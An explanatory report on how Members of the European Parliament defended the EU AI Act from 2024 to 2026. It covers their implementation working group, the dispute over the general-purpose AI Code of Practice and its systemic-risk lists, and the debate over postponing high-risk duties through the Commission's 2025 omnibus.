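# How Members of the European Parliament have defended the EU AI Act against weakening, 2024 to 2026

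## The Act, its negotiators and Parliament's working group

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin in later stages. Well before the last stage, the European Commission (the EU's executive), national governments and companies began pressing to soften, postpone or amend it. Several, but not all, of the Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated the text pushed back, though not on every point. The MEPs disagree, among other things, about whether a given change weakens the Act or makes it workable.

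### What the Act regulates, and from when

*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists the practices banned under the Act's strictest tier. They include manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and using software to infer people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety purposes. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person.

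Most of the later argument concerns the next tier down, high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and AI that works as a safety component of such a product can also count as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks, test, check their training data, allow for human oversight and run a conformity assessment before they sell. They can sometimes do the assessment internally, but an outside body may have to take part for some systems, such as biometric ones. A provider that follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write to match the law) is presumed to comply.

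A system in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless it profiles people. Madiega credits this filter to Parliament, while European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the institution's own history of the file, lists a similar layer in the national governments' position of December 2022. In both accounts, the idea of narrowing the high-risk tier originated with the Act's own makers.

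Chatbots and deepfake generators carry only duties of transparency, and a spam filter carries none.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Providers of systemic-risk models who do not follow it must show compliance by other adequate means.

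Article 113 set the original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* reproduces:

- **2 February 2025:** the bans and the general provisions.
- **2 August 2025:** the GPAI duties, the rules on supervisory authorities and most penalties. Fines on GPAI providers would wait another year.
- **2 August 2026:** nearly everything else, including the duties for Annex III systems.
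- **2 August 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems under Annex I.

Amendments in 2026 changed the Act's high-risk dates, moving the one for Annex III to 2 December 2027, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* records.

### Who can change it

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the Act. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then both approve it. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes them as deciding "on an equal footing". In practice, each settles its own position first, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in trilogues, mostly closed talks that produce a common text. The trilogues on the original Act ran from June to December 2023. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

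MEPs have a real vote on any amendment to the Act, but much less influence over the documents companies use to apply it day to day. Parliament does not approve any of these documents. The Commission writes the guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" or a banned practice. Independent experts selected by the Commission led the drafting of the GPAI code of practice, and CEN and CENELEC write the standards.

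MEPs rely mostly on persuasion here, but Madiega points out that Parliament can also formally object to harmonised standards and to the Commission's delegated and implementing acts, the two kinds of secondary rule through which the Commission fills in a law. A delegated act, such as one that changes the list of high-risk uses, cannot take effect if Parliament objects in time. If Parliament objects to a standard or an implementing act, the Commission still makes the final decision. These powers do not cover guidelines, or a voluntary code unless the Commission approves it through an implementing act.

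Madiega cites early academic criticism from Ebers and colleagues, who complained that the 2021 draft gave too much regulatory power to private standards bodies, with little democratic oversight and no judicial means of controlling the standards afterwards. The complaint looks stronger in hindsight. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons why the compliance burden was "heavier than expected": the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. MEPs controlled neither delay, but they had to vote on a law that cited both as grounds.

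### The negotiators

MEPs sit in party groups by political family rather than by country. One MEP, or sometimes two, leads Parliament's work on each bill as rapporteur, and the other groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill and negotiate for them. When the Commission presented the AI Act in 2021, Parliament's committees quarrelled over which of them should handle it, as Kroet recounts in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*. The internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties, justice and home affairs committee (LIBE) ended up sharing it, with one co-rapporteur each.

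The table lists the people most important to later events. The "AI Omnibus" in the last column is the package of amendments the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025.

| MEP | Group and country | Role in the original negotiations | After the June 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | Socialists and Democrats, Italy | AI Act co-rapporteur (IMCO) | Stayed; shadow on the AI Omnibus |
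| Dragoș Tudorache | Renew (liberal), Romania | AI Act co-rapporteur (LIBE) | No longer an MEP |
| Axel Voss | EPP (centre-right), Germany | Shadow rapporteur | Stayed; shadow on the AI Omnibus |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew, Germany | Shadow rapporteur | Stayed; shadow on the AI Omnibus |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA, Netherlands | Shadow rapporteur | Stayed; shadow on the AI Omnibus |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA, Germany | Shadow rapporteur | Stayed |
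| Michael McNamara | Renew, Ireland | None | New; Omnibus co-rapporteur (LIBE) |
| Arba Kokalari | EPP, Sweden | Neither rapporteur nor shadow | Omnibus co-rapporteur (IMCO) |

The later appointments, reported in Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, show a good deal of continuity, but neither of the two MEPs who led the work on amending the Act had been a rapporteur or shadow on the original. McNamara sat in the Irish parliament until 2024, according to IAPP's *Michael McNamara*, and won a European seat for Ireland South that June. CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache* introduces Tudorache as a former MEP, so he could still speak about the Act but no longer vote on it.

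Not everyone who negotiated the Act defended all of it. Voss was an EPP shadow rapporteur and wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion (European Parliament, 2023). Yet on 5 March 2024, eight days before Parliament's final vote, Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) reported that many in the EPP were unhappy with the compromise and that Voss had drafted suggestions for how the Commission could fix its supposed weaknesses. The centre-right's wish to revise the Act therefore predates its entry into force.

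### The working group

Parliament has traditionally had little to do with a law after passing it, but in July 2024 MEPs from IMCO and LIBE decided to stay involved with the AI Act through a joint working group. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*, described the group as a copy of those that already followed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on online platforms and on the largest technology companies, and said it was meant to keep political pressure on the Commission. According to CADE Project's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, the two committees were particularly worried about how much of a role civil society would get and how openly the Commission was staffing its AI Office, the new unit that oversees GPAI models and coordinates the Act's application.

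The legal affairs committee soon asked to join the group, which IMCO and LIBE had at first planned for themselves. On 14 October 2024 the LIBE coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each party group in the committee, approved the working group. Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group*, described the former Belgian prime minister Sophie Wilmès as the favourite to chair it alongside Benifei. The post went instead to McNamara, then in his first months as an MEP, as Kroet reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. Benifei represents IMCO and McNamara represents LIBE.

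The group's formal purpose is "monitoring and scrutinizing" how the Act is put into practice, according to Parliament's notice, which Regulamento IA's *Working Group* reproduces. MEPs modelled it on older groups, whose members question Commission officials and industry representatives, examine delegated acts and report back to their committees. The group cannot give the Commission orders, block guidelines or amend laws, and any formal objection has to come from Parliament itself. Most of its meetings are private, so outsiders know them largely through the co-chairs' accounts, and it is hard to tell how often the Commission changed course because of something said there.

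The first meeting, with the AI Office, took place in Strasbourg on 24 October 2024. *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress* (Bertuzzi, 2024) listed the agenda as the code of practice, the coming guidelines on the bans and a voluntary scheme for early compliance. MEPs had no vote on any of the three. They asked only for the list of participants in the code and a chance to give its chairs their views on the first draft, and they later used that chance. Benifei used stronger language in an interview published the same day, saying that missteps at this stage might be "disastrous" (Bertuzzi, 2024, *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*).

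On 27 January 2025, six days before the Act's bans took effect, the Commission had still not published its guidelines on what they covered. "The process of drafting these guidelines is not transparent," Benifei told IMCO that day, according to Stieffatre's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. He said MEPs could not see the latest draft and the Commission was paying too little attention to warnings about harm to individuals. The complaint was more than routine because companies had so little time left before the bans applied. At the same meeting, the German EPP member Andreas Schwab called for more staff, but his demand concerned the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. MEPs' early concern about the AI Office was how it recruited, and their fuller complaint about its expertise came later.

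The co-chairs continued reporting to committee through 2025 and into 2026, according to the European Parliament's list. On 4 February 2026 the group heard from the drafters of a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and then from Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on the AI Omnibus. A month later Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI under the Act, explained his preparations to the group. He had asked those institutions to check their systems for banned practices, and they reported finding none. How reassuring that is depends on how far one trusts institutions to report on themselves. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, also thanked Parliament for help in the budget procedure, which had let him recruit for his new AI unit. Parliament therefore has one concrete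 way to influence enforcement, through funding, though that power belongs to the budget process and not to the working group.

The co-chairs held a first exchange with national parliaments on 8 December 2025 and another in Brussels on 15 April 2026, during two "AI days" for national MPs. The April exchange was about regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments in which companies can test AI systems before release. Keuten (2026), a Belgian MP who attended, reported on the discussion to his own chamber in *Échange interparlementaire*. By April 2026 the group was meeting monthly and also had members from the legal affairs, industry and culture committees.

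Benifei said that only eight of the 27 member states had named a market surveillance authority as their central contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Germany and Lithuania had chosen a single authority, Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among sectoral regulators, and Austria and Croatia had not designated any. Benifei asked whether the authorities had enough money and independence, and whether national parliaments had looked at these choices at all. McNamara asked how much progress had been made on the sandboxes, given that the Council wanted to postpone their deadline from August 2026 to December 2027.

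Some of the answers supported the case for more time. A Portuguese member said that his country had given the job to its telecoms regulator, which did not yet have the expertise, and that the Commission had also struggled to staff the AI Office. Benifei agreed about the shortage. He said that private companies can offer far better terms, and that recruitment rules should let the AI Office hire the best people, "not only" those with a sense of duty or a passion for AI ethics. He wanted a stronger AI Office, and on this point he welcomed the Omnibus, which would give the office more to do.

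Both co-chairs repeatedly raised the problem of fragmentation. McNamara called it one of the failings of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and said the AI Act's drafters had deliberately tried to avoid it. Benifei raised it in relation to a French bill that would presume, under certain conditions, that an AI provider had used a copyrighted work. Many of the Act's supporters might like the bill, and he took no position on its content, but he called it problematic because separate national rules would make European countries compete with one another. He evidently thought that defending the Act included opposing governments that wanted to go further on their own.

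## The dispute over the Code of Practice, 2024 to July 2025

The first long dispute between the Act's negotiators and the Commission was about the voluntary Code of Practice for GPAI providers. It began in July 2024, before anyone had written a draft, when a group of MEPs that included Benifei asked the AI Office to let civil society, academics and other businesses join providers in the drafting. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported that they objected to the Commission's plan to "initially involve only interested providers". They feared that the companies dominating the market would define good practice on their own terms.

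They got most of what they wanted, although it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reported around 1,000 participating stakeholders.

Benifei then reported to IMCO on each draft. On 12 December 2024 he said that parts of the first draft needed to be clearer and stronger. Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* reports that the working group wanted providers to share enough information for others to check their models for bias and compliance with data protection law. It also wanted a clearer method for deciding what counts as a systemic risk, and a duty to have an independent expert assess such risks. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports that on 17 February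 2025, after the second draft came out, Benifei still had "serious concerns" about how much providers would reveal about their training data, especially to companies building products on their models.

The third draft met some of these requests. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), a digital rights group, credited it with a stronger duty to obtain outside assessments, starting before a model's release. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found that companies building on a model would still learn very little about its training data. The outside assessors would only have to examine risks that the provider had identified. The scope of their assessments therefore depended on which risks a provider had to look for, which the drafters had just changed.

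### What the third draft changed

The first draft of the code treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced disinformation with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination, according to Meyer (2025) in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

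*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published on 11 March 2025, split the risks into two lists. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to assess the four risks on the first list: large cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The second list, for "potential consideration", covered risks to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and the risk of child sexual abuse material. It also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, so the drafters had not singled out fundamental rights for demotion.

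A signatory would have to assess a risk from the second list only if it could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Signatories would also have to define risk tiers, including a level they would treat as unacceptable, for the four main risks, but tiers would be optional for the rest.

The critics' word "voluntary" is therefore a simplification, because a provider that foresaw a qualifying risk of mass discrimination would have had to assess it. But providers judged for themselves whether they foresaw such a risk, and Oliver and colleagues encouraged the critics' reading when they described these as risks "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

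The drafters gave several reasons, including that other parts of the AI Act, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act could deal better with some of the risks they had moved, even though those risks were serious. CDT reviewed these laws and found large gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and contains no duty to assess risks to rights. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, and a product built on a very powerful model may fall outside the high-risk tier. Even where the product is high-risk, its maker usually cannot redesign the underlying model. CDT's account of the gaps is convincing, but it does not by itself prove that the Act requires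 the Code to fill them.

The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. A coalition of civil society groups replied, in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to cover human rights or child abuse material. If the Code followed company practice, it would have the same omissions.

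### The letter to Virkkunen

On 25 March 2025, five days before the deadline for comments on the draft, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. Five were sitting MEPs: Benifei (Socialists and Democrats), Voss (EPP), Hahn (Renew), and van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky (both Greens/EFA). Two were former MEPs who had been shadow rapporteurs, Deirdre Clune of the EPP and Petar Vitanov of the Socialists and Democrats. The eighth was Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had represented the national governments in the talks during Spain's Council presidency.

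Tudorache, the other AI Act co-rapporteur, did not sign. His departure from Parliament alone does not explain this, since Clune and Vitanov had also left and still signed. Voss's signature is more surprising, because a year earlier he had been drafting suggestions for how the Commission could fix the Act's supposed weaknesses. He wanted a lighter law, but evidently objected to rewriting it through a code.

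The signatories began with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which includes harm to fundamental rights and society at large as well as to health, safety and public security. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes among its examples. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate these risks. The negotiators argued that providers must therefore assess risks to rights and democracy, and that making this voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

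The signatories then turned to the Act's purpose, set out in Article 1, of ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". It would be odd if providers of the most powerful models had to give these the least attention. The signatories imagined a provider whose model adopted extreme political positions or helped a foreign state to manipulate an election.

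The signatories' most technical charge was that the drafters had confused which models the systemic-risk rules cover with what the providers of those models must assess. Under Article 51, a model can qualify through its high-impact capabilities, or because the Commission designates it on criteria that include its size and reach. The signatories held that capability matters only in deciding whether a model is covered, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk it may pose. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform qualifies by its size and must then assess a set range of risks. In their view, the third draft had applied the capability test again to each risk.

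Finally, they quoted the EU Court of Justice's ruling in case C-355/10, under which the legislature must adopt the essential rules on a subject itself and may not delegate them. They wrote that using a code to "reinterpret and narrow down" an agreed law was "dangerous, undemocratic" and created legal uncertainty. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not improve.

### Does the legal argument hold?

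The argument has a weakness in the definition it relies on. Article 3(65) opens by limiting systemic risk to risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The signatories quoted the list of harms later in Article 3(65) but not its opening words. The capability test for individual risks came from the law that Parliament and the Council had adopted, not from the drafters.

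The MEPs also cannot settle the matter by recalling what they intended, because a letter that some of the negotiators wrote a year after the vote is not part of the Act. The civil society coalition gave the letter too much weight by citing it as confirmation that the drafters had misread the law.

Even so, the drafters' reading fits poorly with the rest of the Act. If the Commission can designate a model because of its reach, the provider of such a model might find few risks specific to frontier capabilities, and so have little to assess. Recital 110 names bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them on a secondary list. CDT also disputed the assumption that rights risks fail the capability test, citing research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If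 that is right, at least some discrimination grows with capability.

The negotiators' objection to ranking risks is stronger than their objection to the capability test. *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports their view that the hierarchy itself contradicted the Act. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside safety and public security, and nothing in it requires providers to assess cyber-attacks in every case but discrimination only under certain conditions. *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (DutchNews.nl) quotes Van Sparrentak's own complaint about "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", which describes the draft more accurately than the letter's phrase "entirely voluntary".

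Another argument against the MEPs' objection is that the Code is voluntary, so a provider can decline to sign. The third draft's preamble also stated that gaps in the Code did not free providers from their duty to assess systemic risks, so the drafters could not remove rights from the law and did not claim to. For the same reason, the Court's ruling on delegated powers applies only loosely to a voluntary code. It would apply more closely if the Commission approved the Code through an implementing act, which, as *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains, would give the Code general validity in the EU.

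A voluntary code can still shape what companies do. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the AI Office was to use the Code in judging whether they complied with the Act. A company that followed the Code carefully would have had little reason to look for risks that the Code treated as secondary. The MEPs overstated the legal case, but their worry about how the Code would work in practice was reasonable.

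The first official answers were cautious. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would reply in due course and that it "reserves its position" until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired one of the drafting groups, acknowledged the letter's strong wording on the law's scope and said the drafters looked forward to further discussion. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and left thinking there was "space for improvement". He suspected American pressure behind the change, and thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

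### What the final Code gave the MEPs

The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), changed how providers must look for risks to rights and democracy, but kept the same four risks as the only ones that every signatory must treat as systemic.

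| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Risks to rights and democracy | Assess if reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Consider when compiling a list of possible systemic risks; assess fully those that qualify |
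| Capability test for these risks | Yes | Yes, as an "essential" characteristic |
| Dangerous capabilities to consider | No entry on fundamental rights | Includes capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights |

Suppose a provider's model rates job applicants differently by ethnic origin. Under the final Code, the provider must consider non-discrimination as an example when it lists possible systemic risks. It then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. If so, the provider must work out scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before selling the model. But if older, weaker models show the same bias, the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and take it no further.

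The MEPs thus won a duty for providers to look for these risks, but no guarantee that any of them would receive a full assessment. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the final text as an attempt to "split the difference". That seems fair as to procedure, but the drafters gave up very little on the legal question. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They also urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier, which would make it easier for providers to set rights risks aside.

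### A compromise the co-chairs defended

The day before publication, MEPs from several groups sent the Commission written questions about "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The MEPs included Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They asked how the Commission could speak of due process when it had not consulted Parliament on such large changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text. The complaint was much the same as in July 2024, although some 1,000 participants had since taken part in the process.

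"Removal" was probably too strong a word for the change to public transparency. The second draft had required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions, while the third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate risk. The final Code still makes companies publish summaries, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had the opposite complaint, telling Andrews that the Code remained too prescriptive, went beyond the Act and put a heavier burden on signatories.

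Benifei criticised the late changes and defended the result at almost the same time. He told Andrews that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had "no excuse not to uphold the Code" because they had also won "important concessions". On 16 July he and McNamara, as co-chairs of the working group that monitors the Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", in a statement reported by MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure behind it. They urged every provider to sign the Code and apply it in full, and asked the Commission and governments to resist attempts to dilute it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

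The two positions are compatible. By mid-July the text was final, and further attacks from the MEPs who wrote the Act would have given reluctant companies another reason not to sign. Meta refused to sign anyway. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment of the Code's adequacy, and the GPAI duties began to apply the next day.

The co-chairs' main reservation was that the Code would work only if the AI Office could monitor companies and act against those that fell short. Under the July 2025 timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for those already on the market. The Code's drafters doubted that the office had enough staff, and wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the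 Act overall. Benifei was still pressing the point with national MPs in April 2026.

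## From opposing any delay to voting for fixed dates, May 2025 to March 2026

In the spring of 2025, while the Code of Practice was running late, governments and companies began asking the Commission to "stop the clock" by postponing the dates on which parts of the AI Act begin to apply. From the start, some MEPs thought a short delay sensible and others opposed any delay. By March 2026, most MEPs in each camp had voted for the same two dates.

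### Calls for a pause in 2025

Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, promoted a pause for parts of the Act at a meeting of ministers in early June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. The Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted two more years for everything that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to stopping them. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported that Virkkunen told the ministers she would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

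In July, business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties, which were weeks away, according to Out-Law News. The Commission refused. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, as quoted in The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

The denials continued into the autumn. In September Yvo Volman, a Commission official, told LIBE that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. On 23 September Virkkunen said that she opposed delaying the Act, as reported in Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). Denmark, which had taken over the Council chair, kept pushing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said that companies had no standards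 to comply with, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?", according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Eight weeks after Virkkunen's statement, the Commission proposed a delay. Volman's carefully worded statement remained true, since the proposal left the bans and the GPAI duties in force. Virkkunen's position is harder to reconcile with the proposal, although she had also said that the standards had to be ready and the national authorities in place.

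### What MEPs said at the time

McNamara was open to a delay early on. In mid-2025, after the Code had missed its original deadline of 2 May, he said that companies "need time and need to know what it is they have to adhere to". He called a delay "acceptable" but worried that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed to work (Duball, 2025, *Navigate 2025*). On 4 June, Aura Salla, an EPP member, similarly said that a short delay might help the EU to "get our act together", but that constant revision would leave companies unsure of the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*).

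Voss was warier. CEPA, a think tank, paraphrased him as arguing that endless talk of rewriting the Act created uncertainty and damaged the EU's reputation as a serious rule-maker. But Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original trilogues that the deadlines were too short for regulators and companies. Zenner himself thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as if it would "basically give up all of our values" at the first opposition. He argued for staying the course at greater length in *Don't abandon our values*, but he wrote it expressly in a personal capacity, so it can't be taken as Voss's view.

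Benifei, one of the AI Act's two co-rapporteurs, played a visible part in the debate over the delay. The other, Tudorache, does not appear to have taken a prominent public position on it since leaving Parliament.

### Three letters on a leaked draft

In November 2025 a draft of the Commission's plans leaked about a week before publication, and three party groups wrote to the Commission within two days. All three letters covered data protection as well as the AI Act, but they differed sharply on delay.

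The Socialists wrote first, on 11 November. Benifei signed S&D's *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025) as "AI Act Rapporteur", alongside five colleagues. They told Virkkunen that the group "firmly opposes any delay" because a delay would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. Instead, they wanted the Commission to finish the standards and guidance quickly. They also objected to amending a law before it was fully in force and without a fact-based assessment.

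Their "red line" was Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They wrote that removing it would go far beyond simplification.

Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak were among the ten signatories of Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), dated 12 November. They argued that postponing the rules because the standards were late would remove the incentive to finish the standards and reward "those that have made an effort to slow the standardisation". The Greens did not name anyone or give evidence of deliberate obstruction, so the accusation is hard to assess. The argument about incentives does not depend on it, because a company that dislikes the rules has no reason to hurry the standards along if late standards delay the rules.

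Renew wrote on the same day, and its five signatories included Hahn and McNamara. Renew Europe's *Digital Package* (2025) does not mention a delay. Its one specific complaint about the AI Act was that the leaked draft dropped a registration duty. Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall in a sensitive area but pose no significant risk. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and must then enter them in an EU database. Renew objected that if this duty were dropped, providers could exempt themselves "without any public trace or scrutiny".

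| | Socialists and Democrats | Greens/EFA | Renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Opposed outright | Opposed, as a reward for slow standards | Not mentioned |
| Registration of exempted systems | Wanted to keep it | Wanted to keep it | Wanted to keep it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Removal a red line | Warned against changes | Not mentioned |
| Duty to ensure AI literacy among staff | Wanted it strengthened | Wanted to keep it | Not mentioned |

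Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* that Leïla Chaibi, a French member of The Left, planned a written question about the influence of American technology lobbies on the omnibus. The question was to have about thirty co-signatories from The Left, the Greens and the Socialists.

The shift in Parliament came from the Socialists and the Greens, who dropped their opposition to delay. Renew had not addressed delay in its letter, and McNamara, a Renew member, had accepted the idea months earlier, so he had no position to retract.

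### The Commission's conditional clock

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. It said a delay was needed mainly because governments had been slow to designate national authorities and assessment bodies, and because the harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing. Laura Caroli, who had worked on Parliament's side of the original negotiations, explained how the new timetable would work in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025).

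Once the Commission decided that the standards and other tools were ready, systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring, would have six months to comply with the high-risk duties, and systems under the product laws in Annex I would have a year. Without such a decision, the duties would still begin in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had declared everything ready on 1 October 2026, the duties for a hiring system would have begun on 1 April 2027, and those for AI in a lift on 1 October 2027. A company planning its products in early 2026 could not have known whether to prepare for those dates or for the final deadlines many months later.

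The groups' letters had mixed results. Aziz-Rohlje (2025) reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Renew credited its own pressure with persuading the Commission to leave the definition of sensitive data alone, which was a point of data protection law. On the AI Act, the Commission still proposed to delete the registration duty that all three groups had defended, although Caroli pointed out that registration required only nine pieces of basic information. It also proposed to replace the duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage it. Caroli's account lists no change to Article 27, the Socialists' red line.

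Outside Parliament, the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" changes, while the European consumer organisation BEUC called the package deregulation that would benefit Big Tech almost exclusively, according to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Hahn sounded closer to the industry association than the letter she had just signed might suggest. She called the omnibus "much needed simplification" but added that defending citizens' rights remained at the core of EU digital law.

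### Why most opponents accepted a delay

The Socialists' alternative in November was to finish the standards faster. By March 2026, the high-risk duties were due to begin in less than five months, and MEPs expected that key standards might not be ready in time.

The law can apply before the standards are ready, which weakens the case for delaying it. The standards are voluntary, as Caroli pointed out, so a company can show that it complies in some other way, though this will probably cost more and carry more legal risk.

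The missing authorities are a better reason for delay. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Armangau that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Without these authorities, outside assessment bodies cannot get the official status they need to do assessments under the Act. The governments asking for more time had therefore caused part of the problem, and it is fair to criticise them for it. Even so, a provider whose biometric system requires an outside assessment would be unable to get one, however willing it was to comply.

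MEPs were also short of time because the Commission had put the new dates in the same bill as all its other amendments. Caroli thought Parliament and the Council could have passed a separate bill on the postponement within a couple of months. If negotiators had failed to agree on the whole package before 2 August 2026, the original duties would have taken effect, perhaps only for a few months until a later deal suspended them. An MEP who opposed the delay in principle could still reasonably think this outcome worse than a delay, because companies would have had to prepare for rules that might soon be suspended.

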